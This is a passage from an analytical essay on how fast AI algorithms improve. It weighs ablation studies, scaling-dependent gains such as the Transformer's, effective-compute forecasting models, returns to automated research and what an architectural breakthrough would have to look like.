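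The bias can also go the other way, if the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data. In simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, Whitfill got an estimate of 93% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data use was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was 0.5.

There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues greatly overestimated the rate of progress. They found a data exponent of about 0.04, while experiments with fixed algorithms give about 0.37. Their estimated rate is divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, required compute would halve about every six years instead of every eight months.

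Much of that discrepancy, though, probably arises because Ho and colleagues generally left out the irreducible loss, which makes every fitted exponent much smaller, as in the xLSTM study. The omission should also shrink the numerator of the rate by about the same factor, so the rate should change little, and they report that including the irreducible loss barely changes the halving time. Whitfill also describes the factor of nine as a first-pass estimate. The general objection still holds, but how much it changes the estimate is unknown.

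### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, measuring the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Improvement | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalizing numbers before each layer's operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding, which marks where each token stands | 1.44 |
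| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the small network at each position | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

The combined gains were smaller than the separate results would suggest. The "retro" Transformer, which reverts four components, lost a factor of 1.33 in efficiency, compared with the 3.55 expected from the individual results. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9×, compared with 21.7× from multiplying the separate gains.

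Their explanation is that components are suited to one another. A modern car with a Model T engine would be worse than a Model T, so this test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. For the same reason, multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will probably overestimate progress.

Even generous allowances for changes the experiments didn't cover leave most of the 22,000× trend unexplained. Multiplying the 7.9× from the tested changes by rough figures from other studies for mixtures of experts (2×), better data (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×) gives about 76×, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

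### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues think the missing factor comes from improvements that help more at larger compute budgets. The first of the two they found is the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in their experiments. Extrapolating their curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs gives an advantage of 352×.

The second is a better balance between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers use most of any additional compute for larger models. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the 2022 formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. By the 2022 formula, the older rule uses 3.7 times as much compute as it needs to reach the same performance. The corrected constants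 from Besiroglu and colleagues lower that figure to about 2.4. The gain from switching grows with the budget, even though the architecture stays the same.

The full accounting for 2023 is:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements counted | 2.6 | 12% |
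| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows together account for

ln(352 × 3.7)/ln(3,360) ≈ 7.17/8.12 ≈ 88%

Most of the remaining 2.6× is the assumed 2× for mixtures of experts. In this accounting, architecture produced most of the progress, but almost all of that share came from a single change in 2017.

That doesn't mean attention alone was worth 352×, since modern recurrent models roughly keep up with the Transformer.

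The accounting also makes progress look slow at small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20× at 10^16 FLOPs, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years. Using higher totals than those in the latest version of the study, Forethought estimated that required compute halved about every 7 months if budgets grew as they did historically, and about every 13 months if they stayed at 10^18 FLOPs.

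### How the reference model changes the rate

If an improvement's value depends on compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model we compare with. Suppose researchers replace design P with design Q in 2018 and then invent nothing else. Q has a multiplier of 10 over P at 10^20 FLOPs, and this multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Compute budgets grow tenfold every two years.

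| Year | Budget (FLOPs) | Multiplier over P | Multiplier over the 2018 version of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10^20 | 10 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10^21 | 20 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10^22 | 40 | 1 |
| 2024 | 10^23 | 80 | 1 |

Software seems to improve by 41% a year when compared with P, but not at all when compared with Q. Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows a forecaster how much the algorithms changed after 2018.

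Using their own estimates, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on compute budgets that grow 4.1× a year. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2× relative to a dense Transformer because they assume that mixtures of experts give a constant 2× gain.

Faster growth in compute also makes the first rate look better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5× a year. At that pace, the 63% would rise to about 75% even with no new ideas.

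This helps explain why the two methods disagree. Transformers gained more from scale than older designs did, but Ho and colleagues used one set of exponents for the whole period, so their formula could count some of that extra gain as steady progress over time. Ablations on a tiny model miss the extra gain because it becomes large only with more compute.

### How reliable is this accounting?

The accounting extends the LSTM and Transformer curves by five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents change the total a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

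The Transformer and the rebalancing still made up most of the total in each case, so their share is more certain than the total itself. But the 88% is a share of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues counted. They tested only a few components, and their total leaves out better data, tokenizers and everything done after pretraining. Their 3,360× is also 6.5 times less than the 22,000× they set out to explain. (They apply that figure to 2012–2023, although Ho and colleagues gave it for 2014–2023.)

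If the 22,000× estimate is right, the two changes account for about 72% of it on a log scale, and the Transformer alone for about 59%. Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's share at a fifth. Most of that difference depends on whether the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. No one has tested this at close to modern levels of compute.

The rebalancing figure has another weakness, because it assumes that developers followed the older rule before 2022. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that, for many models, nobody knows whether developers followed it.

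### Faster estimates since 2023

Studies of more recent models mostly use benchmark scores instead of loss and tend to find much faster progress. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, examined models released from 2023 to 2025 and tracked how the least compute needed to reach each of several scores on a combined benchmark index fell over time. Fitting a line to these records gives a yearly rate of progress for each score.

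The median rate was 16× a year, a weighted average was about 60×, and individual rates ranged from 2× to 30,000×. The highest figure arose partly because xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the scores, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. A week is too short for algorithmic progress to explain that difference. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowered the average to 44× but left the median at 16×.

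Catch-up progress is Scher's term for how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of that model's training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation can't produce a similar saving for the first model to reach a new level of capability.

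These estimates combine several kinds of progress, as two models from Alibaba show. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It is a mixture of experts, so some of the gain probably came from architecture. But Alibaba also trained it on different data, and it reasons at length before answering, so it writes many more tokens and costs more to run.

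The estimates so far compare as follows. The rate for Ho and colleagues is a conversion from their halving time.

| Source | Period | What it covers | Yearly fall in required compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining, measured by loss | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Selected improvements, at growing budgets | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.57× |
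| Scher | 2023–2025 | Catch-up, measured by benchmarks | 16× to 60× |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) falls in between, estimating gains of about 6× a year with its main method. A more direct comparison of models gave estimates from 2× to 400×. The study didn't have enough data to test whether the gains depended on scale.

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, has since made a personal guess for Epoch AI that training efficiency, including the stages after pretraining, improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. One of Ho's checks suggests 2× to 5× a year. It compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same compute to train and does far better on MMLU. Ho also doubts that algorithms alone could explain 10×. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs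 are not very different.

The newest work hasn't settled the matter. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) cited a range of 3× to 60× a year. In October, Tadepalli (2026) wrote in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates still differed by an order of magnitude. A forecaster who picks one should check whether it applies to new frontier models or to cheaper copies of old ones.

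### How much is left for architecture?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to sort out what the word "algorithmic" covers. Byrnes separates five kinds of progress:

- **The core learning algorithm**, including architecture and optimizers. Byrnes credits it with the Transformer itself and perhaps another 10× since 2018.
- **Longer texts.** Early Transformers needed so much memory for long texts that chips sat mostly idle. A 2019 change to attention fixed this but made the models worse, and later versions recovered most of the lost quality. Byrnes considers these changes very important but has no figure for them.
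- **Software tuned to particular chips.** This might give 20× over a careless first version, but it has a ceiling, because no chip can be more than 100% busy.
- **Better training data.**
- **New abilities** that are hard to express as savings in compute, such as those from reinforcement learning.

Byrnes's rough estimate of a 10× gain over eight years works out to about 1.33× a year, close to the 1.24× a year that Patel and Han measured for model recipes, including optimizers. Byrnes raised the estimate from 3–5× after readers listed newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested.

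Byrnes therefore rejects much higher rates for algorithms alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4× a year, which would compound to 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes finds that implausible and suspects double counting. But Amodei was guessing the current rate, which may be higher than in earlier years.

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 shows how easily different sources of progress get mixed up. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by early 2026 a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of benchmarks for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or a halving every nine months. The fall is measured in dollars, and part of it came from cheaper computing and much better training text, so it supports the trend that Ho and colleagues found less strongly than it seems to.

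Recent gains from architecture look larger if we credit mixtures of experts with the 7× or more that Ant Group measured instead of 2×. Multiplying that by the 1.33× from the other components gives a gain of about 9× since the first Transformers. Much of this gain probably came after 2023, when developers had learned how to use many small experts, so it can't explain the earlier trend.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

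One of the largest recent gains in AI performance required no new architecture. Starting in 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Forethought describes this as probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

Epoch AI cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the first reasoning models gained as much on difficult science and math questions as they would have from about 10× more training compute. A gain of that size would take more than two years at the rate Ho and colleagues found for pretraining, and it is about as large as the 9× gain from architecture since the first Transformers. The comparison is rough, because reasoning models use much more compute for each answer, and the estimate covers benchmarks that suit them especially well.

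Other changes after pretraining can bring large gains. According to Epoch AI, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports gains of 5× to 30× for most of the individual methods it examined. These gains may overlap, as those in the ablations did, so multiplying them could overstate the total.

The gains from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. A model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, so pretraining first had to make models good enough to solve some of the problems. For this reason, Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, credits the breakthrough partly to data. Forethought thinks the gains probably grow with compute, but found no study that measures them across compute budgets. Companies publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining, so outsiders can't yet calculate a reliable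 yearly rate for this part of software progress.

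## Forecasts that count design as a multiple of compute

Most quantitative forecasts treat better software as if it were extra hardware. The forecaster takes the training compute C that developers use in year t and multiplies it by S, the efficiency of their algorithms and data relative to some reference year. The product is effective compute:

E(t) = C(t) × S(t)

If developers use 5 times as much training compute as a year ago and their software is 3 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 15-fold. The forecaster then estimates how much effective compute a milestone such as automating all coding requires, and projects when developers will have that much.

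A single multiplier makes sense only if better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Anson Ho noted in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the usual definition assumes this. So these forecasts already assume the conventional view that design changes the coefficients of a scaling law but not its exponents.

### The software term in current models

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast based on the compute needed to train a system comparable to the human brain. Cotra converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in compute and got a median date of 2050. According to Ho, the writer Scott Alexander has argued that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

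Later forecasting models make S depend on research, so AI can speed up its own improvement. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE divide AI research into many tasks and estimate what share AI can automate at each level of effective compute. That share and the compute available for experiments determine how fast S grows.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, instead of the brain, to estimate how much effective compute full automation of coding requires. Its equation for software is

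dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

Here R is research effort, the number of experiments multiplied by "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The number β sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Dividing both sides by S shows that S grows at a rate of R/S^β. If R grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of S settles at that rate divided by β. For example, if β = 0.5 and research effort doubles every year, software efficiency would grow fourfold a year.

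With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model's median date for full automation of coding was late 2030. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, partly because the model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland suspects that data will be scarcer than that.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, presents a simpler version in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR also projects that software will become between 1,000 and 100 million times as efficient by 2035. The forecast date is most sensitive to β and to how quickly automation increases. METR lists how to measure algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties.

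None of these models treats architecture separately from other software. A new design matters to them only through its effect on S.

### How many months a better design is worth

Suppose training compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a developer adopts a design with a constant multiplier m. Effective compute immediately rises by a factor of m. Without the design, the developer would have reached the same level after t years, when g^t = m. Taking logarithms gives

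t = ln m / ln g

A 2024 estimate put g at 4.1. Epoch AI now puts it at 5, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The token savings that Merrill and colleagues projected for Olmo Hybrid, 1.3× to 1.9×, would equal 2.2 to 5.5 months of growth at the older rate and 2.0 to 4.8 months at the newer one.

The same design saves more time if compute grows more slowly, and one reason to expect a slowdown is that training runs may soon stop getting longer. Their duration has increased by about 1.4× a year, which accounts for part of the past growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×.

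Leading companies have also increased their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they use a larger share of the world's compute. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year.

| Constant multiplier | Time saved if compute grows 5× a year | 3.6× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
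| 1.5 (low estimate for hybrids) | 3.0 months | 3.8 months | 5.3 months |
| 1.7 (high estimate for hybrids) | 4.0 months | 5.0 months | 6.9 months |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 6.5 months | 9.1 months |
| 7 (mixture of experts, as Ant Group measured it) | 14.5 months | 18.2 months | 25.5 months |

These figures leave out other software progress. If the rest of the software also becomes 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and we should divide by ln 15 instead of ln 5. A multiplier of 1.7 then equals only 2.4 months of growth. A company that delayed a training run by three months to adopt such a design would gain nothing on that run, though it would keep the benefit for later ones.

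A constant multiplier moves the whole projection earlier by a fixed amount, while a better exponent makes it steeper. If a design's multiplier grows by a factor of k with every tenfold increase in compute, effective compute is proportional to C^(1 + log₁₀k), so one year of growth in compute counts as 1 + log₁₀k years, whatever the value of g.

For the grown models that Chen, Vegesna and colleagues tested, k was about 1.11, which means a gain of roughly half a month for every year of scaling. Mixtures of experts had a measured k of 1.26, or a gain of 1.2 months a year. The k of 2.4 that Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer over the LSTM would mean a gain of about four and a half months a year.

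### What near-parity changes in a forecast

If new architectures behave like the recurrent and hybrid designs tested so far, they will steadily raise S by constant factors, each worth a few months or less. Large jumps and changes in the exponent would be rare. A forecaster could then draw S as a fairly smooth curve and spend more effort projecting the supply of chips, electricity and data.

Forecasts should project data separately from algorithms because the two can improve at different rates. In Patel and Han's experiment, better datasets contributed more than better recipes. Projecting all software progress at one historical rate therefore assumes that developers will keep finding equally good ways to improve their training text.

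The historical rate also depends on how fast compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scaling alone makes models about 1.75 times as efficient each year relative to an LSTM if compute grows 5× a year, and about 1.37 times if it grows 2.5×.

Effective compute, measured against the LSTM, would then grow by 2.5 × 1.37 ≈ 3.4× a year. A forecaster who kept the old software rate would project 2.5 × 1.75 ≈ 4.4×. A slowdown in chips therefore reduces progress twice, and a model with separate terms for C and S includes only the first reduction.

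Even if architectures perform nearly alike at equal compute and data, a change that these curves would miss is still possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer of the AI Futures Model, raises the possibility of including a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the task-length trend. Forecasters would then have to estimate how often such changes happen, and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers is only one case.

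### Returns to research effort

So far, research has depended mostly on people. If AI systems did the research instead, better software would provide more or better researchers, who would improve the software further. If this feedback loop kept making progress faster without more hardware, it would be called a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that this could happen.

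Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Doubling effort therefore doubles efficiency if r = 1 and quadruples it if r = 2. The equation in the AI Futures Model implies that S is proportional to cumulative effort to the power 1/β, so r = 1/β.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling software efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on them. R is then proportional to S, and the growth rate R/S^β becomes proportional to S^(1−1/r). As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before if r = 2, and about 35% longer if r = 0.7.

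One weak point is the assumption that more efficient training yields more AI researchers. Running more copies of a model requires more efficient inference, but most estimates of software progress measure training.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Some estimates are above 1 and others below, with wide uncertainty, and they rest on poor measures of research effort and results.

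The AI Futures Model focuses on research taste because its developers expect faster coding to matter less and less once a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back. If taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of simulations, the doublings would get faster.

### Could a shortage of training compute stop the loop?

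Ho argues that existing estimates of r are misleading because they leave out gains from larger training runs. If most past progress came from a few designs whose advantage grew with compute, researchers contributed less to it than the estimates imply. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would also miss these gains, since they couldn't keep enlarging their training runs.

Ho also credits Eth and Davidson with a correction in the other direction. Estimates of r for language models assume that software progress is about 3× a year, but Ho now guesses about 10×. Faster progress from the same research effort means higher returns.

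This rough calculation combines the two corrections. Over a given period, r is the logarithm of the growth in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the growth in cumulative effort. Suppose an analyst starts with r = 0.7, based on software progress of 3× a year. The last column assumes that larger training runs produced 1.75× of each year's gain, the figure derived from the LSTM comparison.

| Software progress per year | r if research produced all of it | r if larger training runs produced 1.75× of it |
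|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10× | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The result can be well below or well above 1, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured well. After studying the evidence, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than before, but still sees about a 15% chance that software will progress by five orders of magnitude in a year.

Eth and Davidson reply to a related worry, that research needs compute-heavy experiments and that training a model from scratch takes months. They point out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so a lab with fixed hardware could run more tests as its software improved. This is a good reply to a shortage of compute for experiments, but it helps less when a design's advantage appears only in very large runs, because a thousand small tests may not reveal it.

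Near-parity reduces that second problem. If most new designs have a multiplier that stays constant with scale, researchers can measure their value at small scale and accumulate gains without larger training runs.

A 1,000-fold improvement would take about 31 independent gains of 1.25×, since ln 1,000/ln 1.25 ≈ 31. If the gains overlapped as much as those in the "retro" Transformer experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, researchers would need almost 140. Ho thinks large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. But AI researchers much more capable than people might still find them.

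Better data is probably a more promising way around the bottleneck. Ho suggests that automated researchers might improve AI rapidly by building better reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score the results. Capabilities also improved in the year before Ho's essay without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent designs do. But data improvements could also depend on scale. Ho cites work by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of training curves, so gains after pretraining may require large runs.

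Difficulty coordinating researchers could slow the loop even if compute didn't. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. The calculation with r assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the effective effort, so it would overstate the acceleration if each researcher became less productive as more were added.

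### What automated research has achieved so far

AI-run searches for architectures have found improvements, but none nearly as large as the change from the LSTM to the Transformer. In the experiment by Liu, An and colleagues, the agents' best recurrent design still beat the baseline at nearly nine times the size used in the search. But the agents only modified that baseline, and this kind of search is good at finding coefficient gains near a known design.

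A search that selects the best design at one small size will sometimes choose one with a good coefficient and a poor exponent. The Evolved Transformer, for example, came from an older kind of automated search and lost its lead at larger sizes. To avoid choosing such designs, agents would have to train each promising candidate at several sizes, which takes much more compute.

Finding a new kind of architecture would also require deciding which questions to pursue. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports that such work remained difficult for leading agents. The researchers call their findings tentative and acknowledge being known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI.

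OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives more detailed figures on the company's own research. It reports that OpenAI met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labor in the research organization. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

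OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents finished without help. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, the success rates were:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are shares of the tasks researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't mean AI does 46% of the research. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. The 25% figure matters for architecture because a new kind of layer often needs new code to run quickly. Immature software was one of MiniMax's reasons for going back to full attention.

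OpenAI's September report also hints that compute for experiments is scarce. After new security rules restricted work on its Astra model in August, Astra's compute allocation fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed. Researchers quickly shifted compute to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had many more experiments waiting than they had the compute to run. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as agents remove other obstacles.

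The best evidence against a strong bottleneck comes from Anthropic, where METR staff examined internal data for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

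Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to speed up software progress to double the growth rate of effective compute. If training compute continues to grow 5× a year and software efficiency normally grows 10×, software must improve (ln 5 + 2 ln 10)/ln 10 ≈ 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

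The second step is to estimate how much more research labor faster discovery requires. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

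If this is right, automated labor has already produced a large acceleration despite limited compute. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public estimate relies on a benchmark index and falls from 1.9× to 1.4× when METR includes models from all developers. It also combines every source of improvement, so the acceleration could have come almost entirely from better data and reinforcement learning, with little change in architecture.

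## What a breakthrough in design would have to look like

Premise 3 is the claim that the designs people have tried are a fair sample of those that people, or AI systems, could find. If it's true, the near-ties so far are a good reason to expect more near-ties.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, one reader argues that RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and other designs match the Transformer without substantially exceeding it. The reader concludes that they must share a bottleneck and that most gains must come from scaling. Another reader replies that the bottleneck could be a property of the overall approach.

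xLSTM, Mamba-3 and Olmo Hybrid keep most of the Transformer's layout. They are also trained the same way, by gradient descent to predict the next token of mostly human text, and they stop learning after training. Their near-tie with the Transformer therefore seems to be decent evidence that replacing attention with another way of moving information between positions makes little difference to performance, but weak evidence about systems that learn in some other way.

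A breakthrough could take at least four forms: a large one-off saving in compute, a better scaling exponent, a design that learns from far less data, or a new ability that loss doesn't measure.

### A large one-off gain

A new design that needed a tenth of the Transformer's compute at every scale would provide a gain equal to 1.4 years of growth in training compute at 5× a year, or 1.6 years at the older estimate of 4.1×. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 77× at 2017 budgets, which equals 2.7 years of growth at the faster rate or 3.1 at the slower. Redwood Research guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that growth would slow to about 3.5× a year, in which case the tenfold gain would equal 1.8 years and the 77× gain 3.5 years. So even a repeat of the largest known gain from architecture would move a forecast by about three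 years.

The convergence evidence counts most heavily against a breakthrough that gives a constant tenfold saving. Such a saving would show up in any well-run small test, and many teams are looking for one, but none of the recurrent or hybrid designs comes close. The early sign would be several independent teams finding the same tenfold saving over an equally well-tuned Transformer at two or more budgets.

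Intern-S2-Mobius, a recent candidate from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is still far from a breakthrough. Its layers all read from one shared store of knowledge, whereas each layer of a Transformer has its own. According to 机器之心's *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter version reached a similar MMLU score to a Transformer's with 60% of the data. If the two designs use equal compute per token, that is a multiplier of about 1.7, the same as the high estimate for hybrids. A 35-billion-parameter version was also nearly four times as efficient at producing answers, but that saves compute in inference, not training.

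Several ordinary improvements together can also look like a breakthrough. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to a more compact form of attention, a mixture of experts and lower-precision arithmetic, none of which accounts for the 11-fold difference in GPU-hours by itself.

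### Many small gains and the NanoGPT speedrun

People who expect smooth progress often point to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants start from a GPT-2 design with 124 million parameters and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight H100 chips.

METR (2026) classified all 77 training-speed records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, so the average record cut the time by only about 4%. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a schedule, accounted for about 21× of the speedup, which leaves about 1.5× for deeper ideas. By origin, ideas imported directly from elsewhere gave 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0× and newly invented ideas 1.6×.

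A 31-fold gain in under two years is more than 6× a year, but much of it came from catching up with published research. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach treats the contest as a record of progress since GPT-2's release in 2019 and calculates a gain of about 1.6× a year. Architecture was the largest category of improvement, and almost all the time saved came from using fewer FLOPs. None of the changes was clearly scale-dependent. Their benefits were slightly larger in small models, and some of the changes probably work only at one size.

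The speedrun is good evidence that many small changes can add up, but much weaker evidence that large ones don't happen, because the rules fix the data, the target and roughly the size of the model. A design whose only advantage was better performance at 10^22 FLOPs, or the ability to keep learning after training, could not set a record.

One idea invented in the speedrun contest, the Muon optimizer, did spread widely. Developers later used it to train the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Willison (2026) records that many of the later improvements to nanochat, the project that matched GPT-2 for $73, also came from the speedrun.

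AI agents have so far contributed small gains. METR rated none of the four records credited partly to agents as deep, although recent human records were similar. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents spent two weeks and about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. They cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

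### A better exponent

A design with a better exponent can look bad in small tests. Suppose its exponent is 1.39 times the Transformer's, the same ratio that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the Transformer over the LSTM, but at 10^18 FLOPs it needs ten times the Transformer's compute. Its multiplier then grows as C^0.39:

| Budget (FLOPs) | New design's multiplier over the Transformer |
|---|---|
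| 10^18 | 0.1 |
| 10^20 | 0.6 |
| 10^22 | 3.6 |
| 10^24 | 22 |
| 10^26 | 130 |

A researcher who compared the two designs at 10^18 FLOPs would probably drop the new one, which breaks even at about 4 × 10^20. At 10^26, its advantage would equal three years of compute growth. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues measured far milder improvements. At the rate they found, a design that broke even at 10^20 FLOPs would have a multiplier of only 1.9 at 10^26, equivalent to about five months of compute growth.

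Most existing comparisons stop well below 10^23 FLOPs, so they provide little evidence about designs that outperform others only at very large budgets. Forethought describes ideas as lying in pools that become available as training budgets grow. On this view, the number of good ideas in earlier pools is a poor guide to the number in the next.

On this view, growing compute also makes good ideas easier to spot. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would notice. But someone would have to try the idea with a lot of compute, and few labs would use that much on a design that had performed worse in every small test.

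The trend in small tests is more informative than the ranking. The design in the table loses to the Transformer at both 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, but it needs 10 times the Transformer's compute at the smaller budget and only 1.7 times at the larger one. A gap that closes this fast is the early sign to look for, provided that researchers tuned both designs separately at every budget.

### Learning from far less data

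A design that learned from far less data could have a large compute multiplier or none, depending on how much compute it used per token. Suppose it gets as much from D tokens as a Transformer gets from 100D. The data term in the loss formula, B/D^β, becomes B/(100D)^β, so the new model reaches the loss of a Transformer with the same number of parameters trained on 100 times as many tokens. If it uses the same compute per token, its multiplier is 100, equal to 2.9 years of compute growth. A gain that large would have shown up in matched comparisons, and none has.

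Now suppose the design also needs 100 times as much compute per token. Its multiplier is 1, and a researcher who compared the two at equal compute would report a tie. The design would not help while fresh text was plentiful, but it would be extremely valuable once the text ran out. Two designs can therefore nearly tie at equal compute and still differ hugely in data efficiency.

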